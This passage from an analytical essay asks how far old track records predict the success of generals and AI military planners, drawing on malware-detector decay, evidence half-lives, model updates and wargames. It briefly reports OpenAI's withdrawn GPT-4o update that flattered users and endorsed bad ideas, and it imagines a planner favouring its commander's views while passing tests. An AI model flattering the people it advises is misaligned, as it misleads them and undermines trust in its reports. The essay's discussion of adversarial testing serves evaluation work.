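More recent studies also find large declines. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, compared detectors on 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. For detectors that read an app's code and permissions without running it, average F1 was about 0.9 when the training and test apps came from the same period. It fell to about 0.4 when the test apps came from a slightly different period and about 0.3 when the gap was long. Results varied widely, by around 0.3 either way for the short gap.

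The same tests suggest that the detectors kept more of their skill than their F1 scores indicate. One detector originally ranked a random piece of malware as more suspicious than a random harmless app 98 per cent of the time. That figure fell to 82 per cent across the short gap and 84 per cent across the long one. Its F1 fell much further, from 0.92 to 0.40 and then 0.36. The detector could still separate malware from harmless apps fairly well, so its cutoff for raising an alarm may have gone out of date faster than its ranking. A general might likewise still see which of two attacks is riskier but no longer judge well how much risk is too much.

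Estimates of the decline can differ even for the same detector. *Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a detector called CL-Malware fell from 92 per cent on apps from 2017 to 62 per cent on apps from 2021. *MARD* (2026) puts the 2021 figure at 71 per cent. Both papers propose systems of AI agents that held up much better. *Moirae*'s accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 per cent without training on older apps, although by 2021 it was missing nearly a quarter of the malware. These results may be too favourable, because if the underlying AI models were trained on material written after 2021, that material may have covered the malware in the test, giving them the same unfair advantage as shuffling the years.

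### Which half-life applies to a strategist

Nobody has measured a half-life for strategists, so a forecaster has to estimate it from Tarn's own record or borrow it from something else.

Tarn's record provides surprisingly little evidence about which half-life to use. Suppose two forecasters had predicted each of his campaigns in turn, one using a half-life of twenty years and the other a half-life of five. The first would have given the whole run of ten wins a probability of 7.3 per cent, and the second 3.7 per cent. After twenty years, the evidence favours the longer half-life by only two to one.

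An unbroken run of wins is suspect evidence for a long half-life, because it always favours the longest one. A forecaster who never discounts predicts more wins. KataGo's three years without a known weakness would have supported a long half-life until researchers found a weakness. Tarn's run seems to rule out a half-life of six months, which gives it a probability of only 0.13 per cent. But a forecaster who ignored Tarn's record and predicted an 80 per cent chance of winning every time, because the army was strong, would have given the run a probability of 11 per cent.

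More campaigns of the same kind would not settle how much to discount a strategist's old record. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine an old clinical trial with a new one. They give the old trial a weight between 0 (ignore it) and 1 (count it in full). *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when analysts try to learn this weight from the two trials. If all weights are considered equally likely at first, the average weight is 0.5. Even if the trials agree perfectly and have unlimited numbers of patients, the average rises to 0.6 at most.

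Two trials provide only one comparison between an old result and a new one, however many patients they include. Likewise, a general who has fought in two eras provides only one comparison between eras. A clear conflict between the trials is more informative than agreement, because it can push the weight given to the old result towards zero. But Tarn's government would have to lose wars to get that kind of evidence.

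Pawel and colleagues suggest fixing the weight from outside knowledge of how similar the two sets of data are. The sudden-change model needs outside knowledge too. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2019) warns that badly chosen settings, including the assumed rate of change, make that method's predictions worse. Glickman could fit his settings to far more results than any collection of wars provides. His correspondence chess data included 149,731 results just from games between players exactly 50 points apart.

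The remaining option is to borrow a half-life from elsewhere, but the available values differ. The hit rate of Excalibur shells in Ukraine halved in about 2.2 months. With that half-life, Tarn's latest win would count for about 0.0005 of a new one, and his forecast would be 0.50. But a general can stop using a shell once it is jammed, so a device's half-life applies to Tarn only to the extent that his wins depended on the device.

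The Drebin results seem a closer match because they come from a contest between adapting opponents. But Tarn's forecast is 0.84 using the halving time of nearly eight years and 0.63 using the halving time from three months later. Drebin also could not adapt between retrainings, whereas a general can learn during a campaign.

Another problem with borrowing these figures is that performance can fall without the old record losing its value as evidence. If a detector's score halved every year, last year's score would predict this year's exactly, so the record would not be stale at all. The half-life of evidence depends on how unpredictable the changes are, and few studies measure that.

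A forecaster can avoid relying on a single half-life by averaging over several. Giving equal probability to half-lives of six months, five years and twenty years produces an average forecast of 0.73 for Tarn. The average weight falls quickly at first and then slowly, from 0.58 for a win two years ago to 0.19 for one twenty years ago, somewhat like the 1/√δ weights in the study of computer makers. The three probabilities are still a judgement, but other people can see and dispute them.

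Sometimes the decision doesn't require an exact half-life. If the government will give Tarn the command only if his chance of winning is at least 75 per cent, his weights must add up to at least 2, which requires a half-life of at least about three and a half years. His supporters would then have to argue that a victory from 2023 should count for at least half as much as one from late 2026. They could support this by showing that the enemy still has the same army and weapons, but their case would be much harder to make if the enemy had since bought thousands of drones.

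## Updating the AI strategist and testing whether it adapts

An AI strategist with the same ten wins as General Tarn might have been updated so much since earning them that little besides its name is the same. Tarn's supporters can at least point out that he would be the same man in command in 2026 who won in 2023.

Developers can freeze the software so that its whole record comes from one version, but opponents then have a fixed target to study, as KataGo's attackers did. Updating the software may remove a weakness that opponents have found, but part of the record then comes from an earlier version.

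Suppose a frozen planner, one that is never updated, wins 80 per cent of its battles for six months. The enemy then works out how to beat it, and it wins only 30 per cent. A second planner is updated every two months. Nine in ten of its versions win 80 per cent of their battles, but one in ten has a serious fault and wins only 40 per cent until the next update. The updated planner therefore averages 76 per cent. The frozen planner does slightly better in a short war, but its average falls below 76 per cent after about six and a half months and is down to 55 per cent after a year.

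This assumes that every update defeats what the enemy has learned, but KataGo's updates often did not. An update meant to make a model cheaper to run could leave the weakness in place and add a new fault.

A language model that plans for an army may recommend a different route after reading this morning's reports, without being retrained. But its way of responding to reports stays the same, so an enemy could learn how it responds by setting out decoys and watching what the army does.

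### What a record belongs to

An AI planner consists of a model (the trained network), written instructions that set its role and priorities, tools such as a fuel calculator, and the data it receives. Changing any of these can change its plans, so a useful record lists beside every result the version of each part and the staff who worked with the planner.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that most of its pre-release tests had looked good and that none had specifically measured flattery. A planner that began to favour whatever its commander already wanted could also pass ordinary tests.

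Scores for general ability might not reveal such a change. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one index. OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.1, score almost the same on this index (150.0 and 149.8), but they might still recommend different campaigns.

Suppose a planner wins 45 of 50 exercises, its developers replace the model, and the new version wins 3 of 5. A forecaster can count each old result as a fraction of a new one, as with Tarn's old victories, but here the fraction depends on how much the update changed the planner, not on how much time has passed.

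| Weight of each old result | Chance of winning the next exercise |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the old version) | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 (treat the versions as identical) | 0.86 |

Five exercises are too few to choose between these weights. But developers can keep the old version of the software and give both versions the same hundred problems, a comparison no government can make with a general. If the two versions choose nearly the same plans, most of the old record still applies to the new one, at least for problems of that kind.

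The developers should compare individual results as well as totals. Suppose each version solves 80 of the 100 problems, but the new one fails on 15 that the old one solved and solves 15 that the old one failed. The totals match even though 30 results have changed. An enemy who discovers the 15 new failures can try to create those situations.

### How often the models change

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reports that, by Epoch AI's count, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

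When another company takes the lead, the practical difference may be small. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points in seven weeks, while the margin of error on a recent model's score often spans about ten points. An army also doesn't have to switch suppliers each time the lead changes.

But staying with one supplier would not slow the changes much. In Epoch AI's list of release dates, OpenAI replaced its main GPT-5 model four times between August 2025 and April 2026, about once every nine weeks. An AI strategist updated that often would have changed about ten times during Russia's 22-month campaign to capture Pokrovsk, so even the record of a single campaign would combine results from several versions.

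In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026) rejects the use of models that are "months or years old". It directs its digital and AI office to arrange deliveries so that the latest models can reach users within 30 days of public release, and it makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The order requires the ability to deploy a model that quickly, but it does not require every command to switch whenever a new one is released.

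The strategy also calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt", which amounts to keeping M, the interval between changes, below L, the enemy's response lag. However, the enemy can also use a publicly released model, and could start practising against it on the first day, up to 30 days before American commanders have it. The enemy's copy would be imperfect because it would lack the department's instructions, tools and data.

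The memo sets no rule for retesting a system after its model changes. It lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. But it also orders continuous field experiments, with feedback within days and measurements of each system's effect on missions. These experiments could produce a new track record for each version if someone notes which version produced each result.

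An older policy, the department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, was stricter. It required new software tests after a change, to check that the change had not weakened critical safety features. The directive covered autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not software that advises commanders on a campaign.

Thirty days allow some testing. If a realistic exercise takes three days, a new version could complete ten before deployment. Even if it won all ten, there would be a 5 per cent chance that its true winning rate was below 76 per cent, the same as for Tarn's record without discounting. Its successor would arrive about nine weeks later.

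### Judging the fit instead of the record

Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that past reliability is the wrong thing to measure for AI planners, because operators can check a classifier's labels but not a plan. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have no such answer. Finding the enemy's tanks is a puzzle, and working out how the enemy intends to use them is a mystery.

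Pfaff would judge a planner by how well the whole system of people, models and data fits its surroundings and adapts to them. He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is how accurately and clearly the system shows the situation. Inferential fit is how plausible and useful its explanations are. Adaptive fit is how well it revises its view after seeing results. Commanders and their staffs would score all three in every decision cycle and look for trends. A falling score would be a sign that the system's understanding matched the battlefield less well than before.

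Pfaff also cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. Suppose one planner produces bad plans 1 per cent of the time, and its staff, who trust it after a long run of good plans, catch a fifth of the bad ones. Another produces bad plans 5 per cent of the time, but its wary staff catch nine-tenths of them. The army then carries out a bad plan 0.8 per cent of the time with the better planner and 0.5 per cent with the worse one.

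The people scoring fit may share the system's mistakes. In 1943 the German navy's mistaken theory about its Metox receivers would have scored well for plausibility, because some evidence supported it and it suggested a clear course of action. Even the results could have misled a staff looking for feedback, because the Allied sweep rate fell, mostly for another reason, in the month Dönitz banned Metox.

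In his longer monograph, Pfaff requires only that the fit be better than any competitor's. But scores collected over many cycles are themselves a track record, so his proposal still needs one. That record would cover how the system responds when conditions change rather than how often it succeeds.

### Measuring a recovery

Three numbers describe that response: how long the strategist takes to notice that a method has stopped working, how much it loses in the meantime, and how long it takes to recover. If p₀ is the usual monthly result and p(t) is the result in month t after the method fails, the loss over T months is

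loss = Σ [p₀ − p(t)],

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T.

Suppose two AI planners each stop 20 enemy supply trains a month until a countermeasure cuts that to 4 each. One soon finds a mediocre new method, while the other searches more thoroughly and takes longer to find a good one.

| | Quick planner | Thorough planner |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 1 month | 2 months |
| Further time to recover | 1 month | 3 months |
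| Trains stopped per month afterwards | 12 | 18 |
| Trains missed after 5 months | 56 | 80 |
| Trains missed after 12 months | 112 | 94 |

The two totals are equal after nine months, so which planner adapts better depends on how long the war lasts. If a report gave only the recovery time, the planner that recovers faster would always look better.

A strategist that relies on wins and losses alone can take a long time to notice that the enemy has adapted. Suppose a raid normally succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a countermeasure would cut this to 40 per cent. Each failure then triples the odds that the enemy has a countermeasure, and each success halves them. Six failures in ten raids raise the odds about 46-fold, which is strong evidence. Ten raids take ten weeks at one a week, but ten campaigns take twenty years at one every two years.

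A strategist therefore has to watch for earlier signs, such as guards turning up in new places. Pfaff suggests measuring how well a system detects anomalies with an F1 score, the measure used in the malware studies. This works for small, frequent events whose causes people can check later, but much less well when the enemy changes its whole plan.

A strategist can also react too soon. If it drops any method that fails three times in a row, it will respond quickly to real countermeasures. But a method that still works 80 per cent of the time will fail three times in a row on average about once every 155 raids. The Allied squadrons that switched off their radar in 1943 made this kind of mistake. A fair test should include periods when nothing changes, to show how often the strategist gives up a good method.

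### Finkel on recovering from surprise

Some armies have recovered from surprises they failed to foresee. Finkel (2011), an Israeli colonel who worked on ground forces doctrine, argues in *On Flexibility* that armies rely too much on intelligence and on predicting the next battlefield, and that this generally doesn't work. He wants them to prepare to recover from surprise instead.

Marcus (2014), reviewing the book, describes its scale for grading how well an army recovers. The best result is to recover completely and find a response that challenges the enemy in turn. The second is to neutralise the damage without such a response, and the third is to reduce the damage without neutralising it. An army that cannot reduce the damage has failed.

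Finkel applies this to seven cases. He counts four as successes, including Israel's recovery in 1973 and Germany's responses to the Soviet T-34 tank and to chaff, the metal strips British bombers dropped to confuse radar. The three failures are France in 1940, Britain's slow response to German armour and the Soviet campaign in Afghanistan.

A strategist can get back to its old results without creating any new problem for the enemy, and the scale records that difference while the three measurements do not. Its grades do not specify how quickly an army must recover, though Finkel evidently considers speed important, since he counts Britain's slow recovery as a failure. An army could report both the grade and the recovery time, but neither would show who was going to win the war, since Germany recovered from the T-34 and chaff and still lost.

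Finkel chose his seven cases knowing how they ended, so they cannot show how much flexibility improves an army's chances. Marcus would also have liked more cases from guerrilla wars and counterinsurgency. But the Israeli case does suggest where the ability to recover comes from. In 1973, Israel's armoured units lacked a good variety of weapons, which should have made recovery harder, yet their commanders changed tactics fairly quickly. Marcus reports that Finkel credits much of this to unit initiative and an informal culture that encouraged improvisation.

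If an AI planner had advised those units, the tank commanders would have deserved part of the credit for its record of recovery. That record might remain more reliable after an update than a record of good plans would, because the commanders stay when the model changes. But the commanders would also have learned when to distrust the old model, and that knowledge could mislead them about the new one.

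### Tests against fresh opponents

Real surprises in war are too rare to provide much of a record, so testers have to create them. They can train a new program to beat a frozen copy of the strategist, or give human officers records of its past campaigns and a month to plan against it. The opponent has to be new each time. In Go, a defender that could beat every earlier attacker still lost to one trained afterwards, and in Digital Red Queen, beating one opponent was a poor predictor of how a program would do against others.

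AI could make new opponents easier to produce. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT played Russia. In the scenario, the crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard in the Arctic.

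The AI opponent pressed the NATO players hard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the approach, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. This divided the players between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who urged restraint. The AI also made mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Poland does not buy.

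A more serious problem for testing adaptation was that the AI's behavior changed so little that a strategist could learn to beat it without having to notice a change. Participants thought it often increased the pressure whatever NATO did, sometimes as if it had decided in advance. Experts on Russia found it more measured than the Kremlin, which has swung between restraint and sharp, disproportionate action.

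Wolfe attributes much of this to the instructions, which penalised escalation and adjusted each Russian ministry's influence by only 0.1 when NATO used force or diplomatic protests grew. This explanation is plausible, but the institute did not test it by replaying the game with different instructions. Wolfe identifies the model as "ChatGPT 4.0", and OpenAI had released GPT-5 three months before the game. A newer model might play Russia better, but with the same instructions it could still be too predictable.

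The institute was testing the AI opponent, not the NATO players, and it relied on participants and four outside experts to judge whether the AI behaved realistically. Nobody could compare its moves with what Russia would have done. To test adaptation, though, an opponent has to change its behaviour in ways the strategist does not expect, which it can do without being a perfect copy of Russia.

Wolfe's suggestions for later games would help with this. They include making the AI much more willing to take risks after a humiliation and having it pull back sharply when NATO commits a credible force. Testers could trigger such a change without telling the strategist when, then record how long the strategist takes to detect it, what it loses and how far it recovers. They could repeat the game with other changes, and also with no change to count false alarms.

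The department's strategy includes a project called Ender's Foundry, which is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and could host such tests. But each opponent can serve as a fresh test only once. If developers train the next version on its attacks, a later win against it shows only that the training worked, so testers need to keep some opponents away from the developers.

### When a record of adapting goes stale

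A strategist's record of adapting to past surprises can also go stale. For example, a strategist that has learned to recover from new weapons may then meet an enemy that feeds it false reports of success, and its usual way of noticing trouble would fail. An enemy that knows the strategist adapts quickly could also fake a countermeasure for a week so that the strategist drops a method that still works.

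Success can weaken the ability to adapt, which is why Gawrych calls Israel's 1967 victory an albatross for its military leaders in 1973. Armies that have just improvised with great skill could also become attached to their way of improvising.

Testing whether the strategist can adapt to new kinds of surprise would help, but the objection also applies to those results, because the enemy may find another kind however many the testers try. Suppose a strategist has recovered from nine of ten surprises, which gives it a 0.83 chance of recovering from the next one if it is of a similar kind. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the next surprise is of a new kind, where the record is no guide and the chance of recovery is 0.5, the overall chance of recovery falls to 0.73.

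The best reply is that, even if all of this is true, a record of adapting is easier to renew than a record of winning. An army cannot start a war to find out whether its strategist still wins, but it can run an exercise next month with a new surprise. Pfaff's standard also helps, because it requires the strategist only to adapt better than its opponent, not to handle every possible surprise. But the opponent's speed of adapting can also change, so testers would have to keep estimating it from current evidence.

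An army can also limit its losses when the strategist fails to notice a change. If it commits a third of its forces to a new plan and holds back the rest until results come in, a failed plan puts only that third at risk. France lacked such a reserve in May 1940. Holding forces back may make a good plan achieve less or miss its opportunity, but it protects the army even if the strategist has no record of adapting well.
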